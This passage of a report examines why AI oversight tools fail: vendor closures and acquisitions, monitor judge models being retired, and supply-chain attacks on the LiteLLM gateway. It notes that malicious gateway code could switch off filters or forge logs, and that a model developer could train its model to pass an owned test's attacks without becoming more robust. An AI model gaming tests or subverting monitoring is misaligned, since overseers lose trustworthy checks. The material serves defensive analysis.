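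A maintainer's workload depends on how many contributions arrive and how long each takes to check. Suppose a maintainer receives 20 contributions a week and spends half an hour on each, for a total of ten hours. If AI doubles the number to 40 and cuts the checking time to 20 minutes, the total rises to more than 13 hours. With twice as many contributions, the maintainer saves time only if the checking time falls by more than half. Reading less of each contribution would achieve that, but the maintainer would then understand the code less well, which is Wheeler's worry about truck factors.

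Older and simpler bots had mixed results. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (Mens and Decan, 2024) describes research on Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to a project's dependencies. Projects that adopted Dependabot became more up to date, but it suggested too many incompatible updates and sent too many notifications. A study of 93,196 issues opened by a similar bot, Greenkeeper, found that it created a lot of extra work and false alarms. An AI agent should do better if the person sending the proposal has the agent run the tests and correct its work before anyone else sees it.

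Maintainers can protect their time by refusing code from strangers, as Inspect Evals now does, but they may turn away a future successor. In 41% of the projects that recovered in the 2019 study, all the new core developers had made their first commit after the old team left.

### Which findings apply to oversight tools

The findings about people probably also apply to oversight tools. An open-source monitor is hosted on the same websites as other open-source programs, under the same permissions, so anyone who wants to take it over will need the previous owner's consent just as often. Most successors were users first, so if companies run a tool on their own computers, some of them may be able to take it over. A hosted service has almost no potential successors among its customers because they have never seen the code.

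Rescuing an oversight tool may also cost more. A volunteer can usually test a repair to a JavaScript package on a laptop for free, but repairing an evaluation means paying to run it on a leading model, which at Inspect Evals could cost up to $100. That expense may deter volunteers who are already short of time.

It is harder to say whether users of an abandoned oversight tool would react faster than users of npm packages. *Designing Abandabot*, an interview study with 22 open-source maintainers, identifies four things that decide how much an abandoned dependency matters: how deeply it is built into the project, whether alternatives exist, how important its function is, and how much outside pressure the project faces. The travel company has strong reasons to replace an abandoned gateway, because the gateway guards customers' money and an auditor may object to unsupported software. It could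 also buy one from another vendor. But every call to a model passes through the gateway, so replacing it is a large job that managers will be tempted to postpone.

AI oversight tools differ most clearly from ordinary software in how long they stay useful after their last update. Among the 187 projects that failed to recover, Avelino and colleagues found only one whose own description called it feature-complete, so even ordinary software is rarely finished. Still, a date formatter can keep giving correct answers long after its author has left. A filter for AI output becomes outdated much faster, because models, agents and attacks keep changing. Suppose it starts to miss important cases three months after its last update, and the customer takes the npm average of 13.5 months to replace it. The customer would rely on a failing filter for more than ten months, probably without seeing any error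 message.

Customers should therefore wait much less time before acting on an inactive oversight tool than researchers wait before calling a package abandoned. Waiting one or two years suits a study, which needs to avoid labeling active projects as abandoned. Six months without a release would be unremarkable for a mature Java library, but for a collection updated as often as Inspect Evals, it would be a good reason to write to the maintainer and start testing a replacement.

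## What happens when a vendor is bought or closes

Users of an abandoned open-source package can keep running it for years, but a hosted service stops for everyone on a date the vendor picks. In 2025 and 2026, several vendors of AI monitoring and testing tools closed their hosted services after being sold or joining an AI developer.

Two vendors that closed services to customers, Humanloop and Neptune, published detailed notices. Humanloop sold a platform on which companies tested and monitored their AI applications. Bowden (2025) reports in *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team* that Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and several other staff but did not technically acquire the company's assets or intellectual property. Humanloop then closed the platform in September 2025. Neptune, whose training dashboard OpenAI had been using, closed its service to outside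 customers in March 2026.

### From the first notice to the deletion of data

Humanloop emailed its customers that it was closing before it told the public. BillinghamJ (2025), in *Tell HN*, copied the email to the forum Hacker News on 17 July 2025. The email gave the closing date as 8 September, 53 days after the post. Humanloop (2025) published a notice on 13 August, 26 days before the closing date. A customer could easily have missed the email if its account was in a former employee's name.

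Neptune (2025) published its plan on 3 December, the day it announced the sale. It closed sign-ups immediately and set the shutdown for 5 March 2026, giving customers 92 days' notice. A customer who needed 60 days to switch could have finished before Neptune shut down. The same customer would have finished seven days after Humanloop shut down if they started when they got its email, or 34 days after if they learned of the closure only from the public notice.

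Both companies stopped charging before they closed. Humanloop ended billing on 30 July and offered partial refunds on yearly subscriptions. Neptune cancelled automatic renewals on the first day and promised hosted customers refunds for any unused paid time, including time lost by leaving early. These terms help customers pay for a replacement while the old tool is still running, but they don't cover the engineers' time, which may cost more than the subscription.

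Customers then have to export whatever they want to keep. For the travel company, that would include the record of every refund the agent proposed, the supervisors' decisions, and the invented refund requests the company uses as a test set. It would also need the instructions for any model that grades the agent's replies, and the thresholds that trigger alerts. An export of logs might not include the thresholds, which may just be numbers somebody typed into a settings page. Links to other systems, such as the one that sends alerts to the supervisors' phones, can't be usefully exported, so someone has to rebuild each of them with the new tool.

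Langfuse's guide for customers leaving Helicone shows that some parts of a move can be harder than others. Langfuse says redirecting new records usually takes less than a day, though it has a reason to make the move sound easy. Customers need a separate program to export old requests, and they have to match users, sessions and tags between the two systems. They export prompts through yet another interface.

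Large logs can also be slow to export. A customer downloading 100 logged requests a second would need 23 days to export 200 million, almost as long as Humanloop's public notice period. Humanloop offered to discuss special exports for customers with very large logs. Neptune published advice on faster exports in January, and on 11 February, 22 days before the planned shutdown, it added instructions for exporting the model registry from its older version, so customers who had finished exporting in December had good reason to check for anything they had missed. WhyLabs offered exports only to enterprise customers with an active subscription.

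Neptune switched off its service at noon UTC on 6 March, 18 hours later than planned. It told users in its *Service shutdown overview* that retrying failed requests would not restore access, and that they could no longer upload results saved on their own computers. Researchers who lose a training dashboard can no longer see their measurements, but if a hosted filter shuts down, a system that lets text through when the filter fails will send unfiltered text to its users. A customer can safely check what will happen by disconnecting the old tool a week before the shutdown, while they can still reconnect it.

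As soon as its service closed, Neptune permanently deleted customers' logs, uploaded files, dashboards and reports, with no means of recovery. It promised that no customer content would go to OpenAI. Humanloop planned to remove data from its servers and backups soon after closing. Deletion protects people whose personal details appear in the logs, but it also destroys evidence. Suppose a traveller complains in October about a refund that a travel company's AI agent refused in June. If the company kept its only logs with a vendor that closed in September, it can't show what the agent did, and source code held in escrow would not bring the logs back.

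Neptune's self-hosted customers, who ran the product on their own computers, also had a deadline of 8 March, when the company deleted the online repository from which their servers downloaded the program. After that, a customer whose server failed would have needed its own copy to reinstall the program. Neptune added the deadline to its notice on 12 December, nine days after the first announcement, so anyone who read the page only once could have missed it.

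Closures of ordinary software can be much slower. Amazon Web Services typically allows 12 months, according to its *Services in Sunset*. Under the timetable in Meta's *Waving goodbye to Workplace*, customers of that office communication tool could read and download their data for nine months after it stopped accepting new material. A long read-only period gives customers who have already switched time to notice anything they forgot to copy.

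Meta was much quicker with Conductor, a tool for running several coding agents at once, which it bought in November 2026. AI Founders' *Your Agent-Ops Vendor Is Now Someone Else's Feature* (2026) reports that the hosted version was due to close 16 days after the announcement and to be read-only for the final week. Conductor is not strictly an oversight tool, and Meta softened the closure with refunds and updates to the desktop version until early 2027. Still, the same company allowed months in one case and days in the other, so customers can infer little from a buyer's size about how much notice they will get.

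### Sales after which the product continued

Some buyers keep the product much as it was. Langfuse (2026) announced in January that the database company ClickHouse had bought it, and that its hosted service, licence and support would stay the same. Langfuse's founders had offers of investment and had not planned to sell, but they expected ClickHouse's engineers to help them improve the product faster. ClickHouse has a commercial reason to look after Langfuse, which runs on ClickHouse's database and introduces new customers to it. More than 50,000 companies use Langfuse, according to its *Press & Media*.

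Other buyers absorb the tool into a larger product. When Cisco agreed to buy the monitoring company Galileo in April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was unclear what would happen to existing customers. Cisco's subsidiary Splunk now sells the tool as Splunk Agent Observability. The monitoring company Dynatrace agreed to pay about $915 million for Arize (Whiting, 2026). Daws (2026) reported in October that the deal was complete. Palo Alto Networks bought the gateway company Portkey to strengthen its AI security platform, and had promised to support existing and new Portkey customers (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

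CrowdStrike has similar plans for Fiddler, which makes the LiteLLM filter that fails open by default, and for Dreadnode, which tests AI systems with simulated attacks. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Dreadnode's technology will go into a CrowdStrike product that checks companies' agents. Fiddler will become a module of CrowdStrike's Falcon platform. A customer who chose Fiddler partly to avoid depending on a large security company would then depend on one.

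A product can also stay open while its owner encourages customers to leave. When Helicone went into maintenance mode, its buyer, Mintlify, promised to help every customer move to another platform. It is less clear what will happen to the platform of Haize Labs, which tested models for leading AI developers and sold monitoring tools to large companies. Dina (2026) reports in *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* that the Haize Labs team has become the research group of Beacon, a holding company with 45 software businesses.

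The evidence for three of the closures is weaker. *WhyLabs* (Cankurt, 2026) names Apple as the company's buyer, but the company's own closure page does not. The account of Literal AI comes from a competitor, Future AGI, in *Best 5 Literal AI Alternatives in 2026* (2026). Juan Luis (2025) passed on the news about NannyML in an online chat group. For the testing companies SPLX and Enkrypt AI, the table relies on Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which lists both as available in November 2026.

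| Vendor | Buyer and date | Notice before closure | Fate of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhyLabs | Reportedly Apple, January 2025 | 45 days | Hosted service closed; code released |
| NannyML | Joined Soda, June 2025 | Unclear | Reported to be shutting down |
| Humanloop | Anthropic hired the team, summer 2025 | 53 days by email | Closed; data deleted |
| Literal AI | No known buyer | Unclear | Hosted service closed; some open-source code remains |
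| SPLX | Zscaler, November 2025 | No known closing date | Available a year later |
| Neptune | OpenAI, December 2025 | 92 days | Closed to outsiders; OpenAI still uses it |
| Langfuse | ClickHouse, January 2026 | No known closing date | Continues |
| Helicone | Mintlify, March 2026 | No known closing date | Repairs and new models only |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI, March 2026 | No known closing date | Open-source version continues |
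| Galileo | Cisco, April 2026 | No known closing date | Continues under a new name |
| Portkey | Palo Alto Networks, completed May 2026 | No known closing date | Joined to the buyer's platform |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda, August 2026 | No known closing date | Available in November |
| Arize | Dynatrace, August 2026 | No known closing date | Joined to the buyer's products |
| Haize Labs | Beacon, September 2026 | Unclear | Team moved to the buyer's research group |
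| Fiddler and Dreadnode | CrowdStrike, November 2026; not completed by 9 November | No known closing date | To become part of CrowdStrike's products |

These cases can't show how often vendors close, because they are a hand-picked list of sales and closures that attracted some attention. A vendor with a dozen customers might close unnoticed. Calculating a rate would require listing every vendor in business on a given date and tracking them all for several years. General statistics on start-up failure would miss some of the risk to customers. Neptune would probably count as a success because it found a buyer, but its outside customers lost the product.

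### When an AI developer owns the testing tool

Promptfoo's customers kept their product after OpenAI agreed to buy the company in March 2026, but the sale created a conflict of interest. Promptfoo tests AI applications by sending messages through their chat interfaces as a malicious user might, recording what works, and refining the attack. Companies use it on applications built with many developers' models, including models from OpenAI's competitors. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

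In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promised that the tool would remain open source and keep supporting a wide range of models. Eight months later, OpenAI appeared to be keeping that promise. According to Agent Security Index, on 9 November the code still had the permissive MIT licence, developers were still changing it, and the latest release was two weeks old. The free edition allowed up to 10,000 test attacks a month. These facts show that the project is active, but not whether it tests every developer's models equally well.

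A developer that owns a test could favour its own model without falsifying any result. Suppose its model and a competitor's are each vulnerable to 20 of the 100 attacks in the test, and to 20 of another 100 that the test leaves out. If the developer trains its model to resist every attack in the test, its failures there drop to zero while the competitor's stay at 20, even though both models are still vulnerable to 20 of the other attacks. If the test is open source, the competitor can train on the same attacks, but the owner sees new ones first. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this with Promptfoo.

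The owner also chooses what to work on next. It might support its own new model on release day and a competitor's a month later, or postpone adding a type of attack that its own model handles badly. Anyone can check an open-source test for unfair questions, but missing questions are much harder to notice. If companies use the hosted version of a testing tool, the owner could also learn from its records where competitors' models fail. Companies can avoid this by running the open-source version on their own computers.

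AI Founders argues that customers valued these tools largely because no AI company owned them, and that after a sale the buyer's strategy decides how the tools develop. The worry is reasonable, but independent vendors aren't fully neutral either, since a start-up that earns most of its money from one AI developer has an obvious reason not to embarrass it. The conflict of interest is also specific to buyers that make models. ClickHouse and Dynatrace may neglect a tool or raise its price, but they have less reason to care which developer's model scores best.

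There is also a good case for such purchases. Promptfoo had 23 staff, and its founders expected OpenAI to provide more resources and access to research on the models. A testing company can usually only report a weakness, but a team inside the developer may be able to fix it in the model, which helps every customer. OpenAI (2026) also plans to build the tests into Frontier, its platform for companies that run AI agents, so they could reach customers who would never have bought a separate testing tool. The buyer and sellers made these arguments when announcing the deal, and no public study has yet compared Promptfoo's effectiveness before and after it.

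Neptune's sale affected competition differently. Niedźwiedź (2025) explained in *We are joining OpenAI* that Neptune would keep developing its tools for OpenAI's researchers but close the service to everyone else. Other developers that relied on the dashboard had to find a new way to follow their training runs, while OpenAI gained the people who knew the tool best. The sale may have improved oversight at OpenAI and somewhat weakened it elsewhere.

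Developers can reduce the conflict by giving a tool away, as Anthropic did when it transferred Petri to Meridian Labs. They can also have outsiders run some of the tests. In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the research company Goodfire assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. A developer's ownership of Promptfoo matters less when someone else chooses the tests and reports the results than when a customer uses Promptfoo alone to compare several developers' models.

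### When the model behind a monitor is withdrawn

A vendor can stay in business and still lose part of its tool. Many monitors and evaluation tools, like Petri, use a language model as a judge. If the model belongs to another company, that company can retire it or stop supplying it.

When a vendor is sold, its own suppliers can cut it off. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX had acquired. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the final day, which gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. OpenAI would not provide Cursor with any new models in the meantime. The contract also gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after Cursor changed owners.

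OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, and accused Elon Musk's companies of breaking earlier agreements. This is one side's account of a dispute between competitors. Cursor is not an oversight tool, but a monitoring company could have a similar contract with the developer of its judge. If a competitor of that developer bought the monitoring company, the developer might cancel the contract. The monitoring company's customers might never have seen the contract that set the notice period. If the monitoring company had 76 days' notice and spent 30 of them choosing and testing a new judge, its customers would have 46 days to check their own settings.

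The ordinary replacement of an old model with a newer one causes less alarm but can still weaken oversight. The monitor keeps running without an error, but the new model may score the same text differently, as Perspective API did after Jigsaw retrained it. The old threshold would then flag different text than before.

Suppose the travel company's judge scores refund requests from 0 to 1 for signs of fraud, and the company holds every request above 0.8. It tries the old and new judges on 1,000 past requests, of which it knows that 50 were fraudulent:

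| Judge and threshold | Fraudulent requests held | Fraudulent requests missed | Honest requests held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge, 0.8 | 45 | 5 | 30 |
| New judge, 0.8 | 35 | 15 | 12 |
| New judge, 0.7 | 46 | 4 | 33 |

In this invented example, keeping the threshold at 0.8 would triple the number of missed frauds. The company might think the new judge was better, because fewer honest customers would complain about delays. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 would restore roughly the old performance. But the company can work out the new threshold only if it still has past requests and knows which were fraudulent. If it stored them only with a monitoring vendor that has since closed, it would have to start collecting examples again.

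A vendor or customer that uses an open-weight model as a judge can download a copy and run it for as long as they like, so they aren't forced to switch. Someone still has to maintain the computers, and the model may become worse at judging newer agents. When only the developer can run the model, customers need to compare the old judge with its replacement before the old one goes offline.

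## What happens when a maintainer's release account is taken over

Customers get no notice when an attacker takes over a maintainer's release account, and the tool usually keeps working. With a sale or closure, they usually hear about it at least a few weeks before it affects them.

### How users come to trust a release

An open-source release usually starts when a developer changes the code through a GitHub account. An automated build, or pipeline, then tests the code, packs it into a release and uploads it to a registry such as PyPI, the download site for Python packages. Finally, the customer's computer fetches the release, often automatically.

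Suppose the travel company rebuilds its gateway every night with the newest version of the tool. Its computer checks that the file came from PyPI. PyPI has checked that whoever uploaded the file had a valid token, a long string of characters that lets a program log in. Neither check shows that the code is harmless or that the maintainer meant to publish it, so anyone who steals the token can publish code to all of the tool's users.

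PyPI can't inspect everything it hosts. Developers create 700 to 800 new projects there every day, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), and the registry relies heavily on outside researchers and users to report malware. The maintainers are best placed to recognise a false release, because they know what they planned to publish. A large team spread over several time zones probably has someone awake when an unexpected version appears, but a small team may not. Attackers published malicious versions of the gateway LiteLLM twice in 2026, both times before 5 a.m. Pacific time, the time zone LiteLLM uses in its reports.

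### The attack on LiteLLM in March 2026

The first attack began with Trivy, Aqua Security's tool for scanning software for known security holes, which LiteLLM ran in its pipeline. On 19 March 2026, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), a group known as TeamPCP used one of Trivy's automated accounts to publish a version that stole credentials. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the likely origin of its own breach, which let attackers publish LiteLLM releases. PyPI also attributes the breach to a token exposed through Trivy.

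At 10:39 UTC on 24 March the attackers released LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded both versions straight to PyPI, so a customer who inspected the public source code on GitHub would not have found the malicious code. That code searched computers for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers.

A bug in the malware led to its discovery. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that the malware accidentally kept launching copies of itself until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer, McMahon, traced the problem to LiteLLM and published the findings through FutureSearch, a company that runs AI research agents. Trend Micro argues that the theft would have continued unnoticed without this bug. That may be too strong, since researchers do scan PyPI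 for malware, but nobody reported either compromised version for the first 79 minutes.

Users who went to LiteLLM's GitHub page for information could easily have been misled. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that the owner's account closed the public report as "not planned" while hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had very likely taken over the author's account too. Maintainers therefore need a way to warn users without relying on the accounts they use to publish software.

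The two first-hand accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM reports about 40 minutes, while PyPI, which quarantined them, reports 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because it comes from the registry's own timeline, and it is also safer for users to rely on. LiteLLM's own warning covered anyone who installed or upgraded the package through PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC.

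The number of downloads overstates the number of victims, since one automated system can download a package many times, but it does show how quickly an update spreads. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time fetched the newest version automatically. Many of those affected may never have chosen LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) found 2,337 packages that depended on it directly, and 88% of them would have accepted a malicious version. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway with its dependencies, were safe because the image used versions set in advance.

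LiteLLM and PyPI deleted the two versions by 16:00 UTC. LiteLLM replaced its maintainers' credentials, hired Google's security firm Mandiant to investigate and stopped publishing releases. It resumed on 30 March with version 1.83.0, built by a new pipeline. Customers could get no new fixes from LiteLLM for six days, even though it was still in business.

Mercor was the first organisation to confirm publicly that the attack had harmed it, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026). The start-up, valued at $10 billion, recruits experts to produce training data for developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It told The Record that it was one of thousands of firms affected. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of Mercor's data. Fortune (2026) mentioned reports that the breach had exposed customers' datasets and details of secret AI projects, but could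 not confirm them. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). A later AI-generated summary, OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), put the total affected at more than 2,500 organisations, though organisations exposed to the malware did not necessarily lose data.

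These accounts describe stolen credentials, and none reports that the attackers interfered with oversight. But they could have, because code inside a gateway can read every prompt, switch off the filters or write false entries in the log, and the gateway would still appear normal to the customer.

### The second attack, in October

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but in October attackers made the new pipeline build, sign and publish a malicious version. LiteLLM (2026) traced the attack to 27 May, when somebody put a file containing an internal tool's master key in a public repository. Staff soon removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

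On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the internal tool, which held a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. With that token, the attacker took control of every repository and, through them, obtained the tokens of two engineers. Two-factor login didn't prevent this, because GitHub issues such a token after login and doesn't require the second factor again.

LiteLLM normally let one engineer start a release but required approval from a special account locked to a device in its office. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that it could publish fixes more often, and any second engineer could approve a release instead. The attacker used the owner's token to redirect the pipeline to malicious code, one engineer's token to start the release, and another engineer's token to approve it. LiteLLM points out that someone with the owner's token could have removed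 the approval rule anyway.

The compromised LiteLLM release, version 1.107.0, appeared on 21 October at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM found out shortly before 13:00, and PyPI had frozen the release by 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen cloud accounts could use. Five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

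### How an outsider became a maintainer of xz Utils

In the best-known case from ordinary software, the attacker became a maintainer instead of stealing an account. xz Utils is a set of file-compression programs that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, mostly alone. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent in useful contributions. The following year, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to let someone else help. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems had limited his time for it. Investigators later suspected that the complaints were part of the attack. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to change the code and publish releases.

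On 24 February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of xz with a hidden backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins were taking about half a second longer than they should and traced the delay to xz. Freund announced the discovery on 29 March, 34 days after the release. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

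The attackers at LiteLLM used stolen credentials, which the real maintainers could revoke. Jia Tan attacked xz with genuine credentials, which makes that kind of attack much harder to detect. But the xz attack took more than two years of work, whereas TeamPCP went from Trivy to LiteLLM in five days.

### What small size explains

The xz project's small size explains much of what went wrong. A second established maintainer could have asked what the odd new files were for and shared Collin's work, which would have made the pressure to accept a stranger less effective. Small teams also react more slowly at night. LiteLLM, for example, had to search for someone with access to its Docker images.

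LiteLLM's size is a much weaker explanation of how the attackers got in. At least ten people signed its reports on incidents and security in 2026, and by October it had a director of security. Datadog Security Labs reports that TeamPCP also moved through Aqua Security's internal GitHub and the security company Checkmarx. Another LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) reports that a separate attack in May put malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, one of them a package from the AI developer Mistral. Attackers chose these targets partly because so many other systems trusted them, and more systems trust a successful project than an obscure one.

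A bigger team can be easier to break into. Suppose each person who can publish releases has a 2% chance a year of losing control of their account, and a thief needs only one account. The yearly risk is about 4% with two such people and 18% with ten. A project that gives more people release rights to survive a resignation therefore raises this risk, unless it also requires two people to approve each release. A thief would then need at least two of the ten accounts, and the chance of that is only 1.6% if the thefts are unrelated. The October thefts were related, because the first stolen token led to the other two.

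### Which defences would have worked

The main defences differ in whether they guard against a stolen account or a dishonest maintainer. The table compares them using the March attack and xz Utils.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March 2026 | xz Utils, 2024 | What it asks of a two-person team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing without stored passwords | Would probably have stopped it | No effect | A few hours of set-up |
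| Two-person approval | Would have stopped it if PyPI had refused other uploads | Might have exposed it, but probably not | Both people for every release |
| Pinned versions | Protected users who had them | Protected users until they next updated | Little; the work falls on users |
| A three-day delay before updating | Would have protected users | No effect | Little, but its fixes reach users later |
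| Reproducible builds | Would have revealed the change if someone had checked | Could have revealed part of it | Technical work, and an outsider to repeat the build |
| Few credentials in the gateway | Would have reduced the theft | Would have limited the damage | Clear instructions for users |

PyPI's Trusted Publishers system lets maintainers publish without stored passwords. It accepts a release only from a pipeline the maintainer has named, and the pipeline gets a token that expires quickly, so there is no long-lived token to steal. In March, this would have blocked a direct upload if LiteLLM had also cancelled its old tokens. LiteLLM adopted the system afterwards, as did Telnyx, a telephone services company whose package TeamPCP attacked three days after LiteLLM's. Trusted Publishers didn't prevent the October attack because that release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline.

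Two-person approval is hardest for small teams. If each of two maintainers is available on 80% of days, and their absences are unrelated, both are available on only 64% of days. If either could publish alone, a release would be possible on 96%. An urgent fix may have to wait until someone returns from holiday, and a project with one maintainer can't use the rule at all. The second person also has to check the release carefully. At xz, that person would have been Collin, and the backdoor was disguised well enough that a tired reviewer would probably have missed it.

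Pinning means a customer names the exact version it wants, preferably with a checksum, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The computer then rejects anything else. FutureSearch points out that a developer who pins LiteLLM protects their own builds, but if they publish a library that accepts any recent version of LiteLLM, people who install the library may still get the newest one.

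With reproducible builds, anyone who builds the public source code gets exactly the same file as the maintainer, so an outsider can compare their own build with the file in the registry. The March releases would have failed this test because the malicious code was not on GitHub. In the xz attack, a script that activated the backdoor was also missing from the public code, but the rest of the backdoor was there, disguised as test files. A comparison might have exposed the script, but projects like xz routinely added generated files to their releases, so a difference would not have looked suspicious. If Jia Tan had put everything in the public code, the files would have matched.

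A digital signature is weaker evidence than a reproducible build. LiteLLM's pipeline signed the malicious October release, and the signature correctly identified the pipeline that built it. According to its incident reports, LiteLLM has signed releases without a stored key since November. This leaves no stored key to steal, but a signature still can't show that the pipeline built the right code.

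The last defence is to limit what a thief can take, since the others will sometimes fail. A gateway is valuable to a thief because it needs credentials for the AI models it calls, often from several providers. The travel company could give it a separate key for each provider, with a low spending limit, and keep the payment system's credentials on another computer. The company should also check the gateway's logs for exposed keys. LiteLLM found on 18 March that some custom filters caused its software to copy API keys into the logs, where anyone with access to the logs could read them.

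### When to wait and when to update

A customer that delays updates avoids some malicious releases but leaves known security holes open for longer. After the March 2026 attack, for example, LiteLLM advised users to stay on version 1.82.6 or earlier until it had verified a newer one. Version 1.82.6 was free of malware, but LiteLLM later disclosed a flaw in how it checked API keys that let attackers insert commands into database queries. The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, so a company that stayed on 1.82.6 remained vulnerable.

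Caution also contributed to a costly mistake at FutureSearch, the company that had reported the March malware. *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) describes how the company habitually stayed a release or two behind, partly because of that attack. In June it upgraded to a version that removed the labels it relied on to charge customers. The AI calls went through normally, but FutureSearch billed almost nobody for six and a half days. LiteLLM had removed the cause three weeks before the upgrade, in a newer line of releases that FutureSearch had passed over. The release notes had mentioned the change and FutureSearch missed it, so the case is also a warning against updating carelessly.

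How much a delay helps depends on how the customer updates. A company that updates by hand once a month, at a random time, would have had about a 0.35% chance of updating during the 2 hours 32 minutes that the March releases were available. An automated build that fetches the newest version every hour would almost certainly have downloaded one. A three-day delay would help the automated build a lot, but it would add very little protection for the company, which already waits about 15 days on average for each fix.

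PyPI recommends delaying ordinary updates by about three days, with an exception for security fixes. Two common updating services, Dependabot and Renovate, make this exception by default. Someone still has to decide which releases qualify, and an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can describe a malicious release as an urgent security fix. The travel company could first install any release announced as urgent on a test computer with no real credentials, and confirm the announcement through a second channel. The delay also works only if other people find the malware in the meantime. If every customer waited three days, researchers who scan new packages would have to find it without the help of an accidental crash on somebody's computer.

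AI has made it more dangerous to delay installing an update, because anyone can now ask a model to compare two versions and work out which flaw the new one fixes. LiteLLM (2026) assumes that attacks now follow the release of a fix rather than the published advisory, as they used to. It therefore tried giving paying customers early access to a fix for a flaw that affected only installations with an enterprise licence and could give an outsider administrator rights over the gateway. LiteLLM offered them the fixed version privately from 6 October and published it on 27 October, a week later than planned because it struggled to reach everyone and make sure they had updated.

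LiteLLM has since made this private service permanent for the most severe flaws, and was considering how to include users of the free version. Until it does, those users get such fixes only when attackers do, and a three-day delay leaves them exposed throughout. Few smaller projects could copy the arrangement. LiteLLM had to build, test and publish every release twice while also adapting more fixes for older versions, and its release engineers spent most of the three weeks on that work. To keep up with this faster schedule, LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the week of the October attack.

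## What happened to government systems that lost their maintainers

Customers outside LiteLLM's private service usually learn of a security hole from public records. The US government pays for two of the most widely used sources, the CVE Program and the National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The CVE Program gives each publicly known flaw in software or hardware its own number, such as CVE-2017-0144. The NVD adds details, including how severe the flaw is and which products have it. A company may rely on both to find out whether its AI gateway, or a library inside it, has a known hole, though neither is an AI oversight tool. No competitor can buy them, but the CVE Program came within a day of losing its contract in 2025, and the NVD has had a large backlog since 2024.

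Government systems lose maintenance in different ways, and not all of them are signs of fragility. A system may stay in use after its vendors stop supporting it, as with the software behind some US radiation monitoring. A contract or a team may end while people still need the work, as happened at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and with 18F, the US government's software team. An agency may also cancel a system because it didn't work or treated people unfairly. Such a cancellation can be a sign of good oversight, so it shouldn't be counted as a loss of maintainers.

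### The contract behind the CVE numbers

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs the CVE Program for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The program gives security flaws numbers so that a scanner, a vendor's warning and a news report can all identify the same flaw in the same way. MITRE doesn't assign every number itself. *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program* counted 453 organisations with the right to do so.

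On Tuesday 15 April 2025, MITRE confirmed that its funding for the CVE vulnerability database would run out the next day. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) describes users ranging from private companies to national intelligence agencies. Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned of harm to critical infrastructure, national vulnerability databases, security tool makers and teams that respond to attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025), MITRE planned to keep the website online but add no new flaws after 16 April.

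Many users would not have noticed this failure. The catalogue would have looked normal to anyone searching for an old flaw, and scanners would have kept running but stopped receiving data on new flaws from it. A company could easily have taken an empty result to mean that its software was safe.

CISA extended the contract that night by using an option already in it. The contract was worth $57.8 million and the option ran for 11 months, to 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025).

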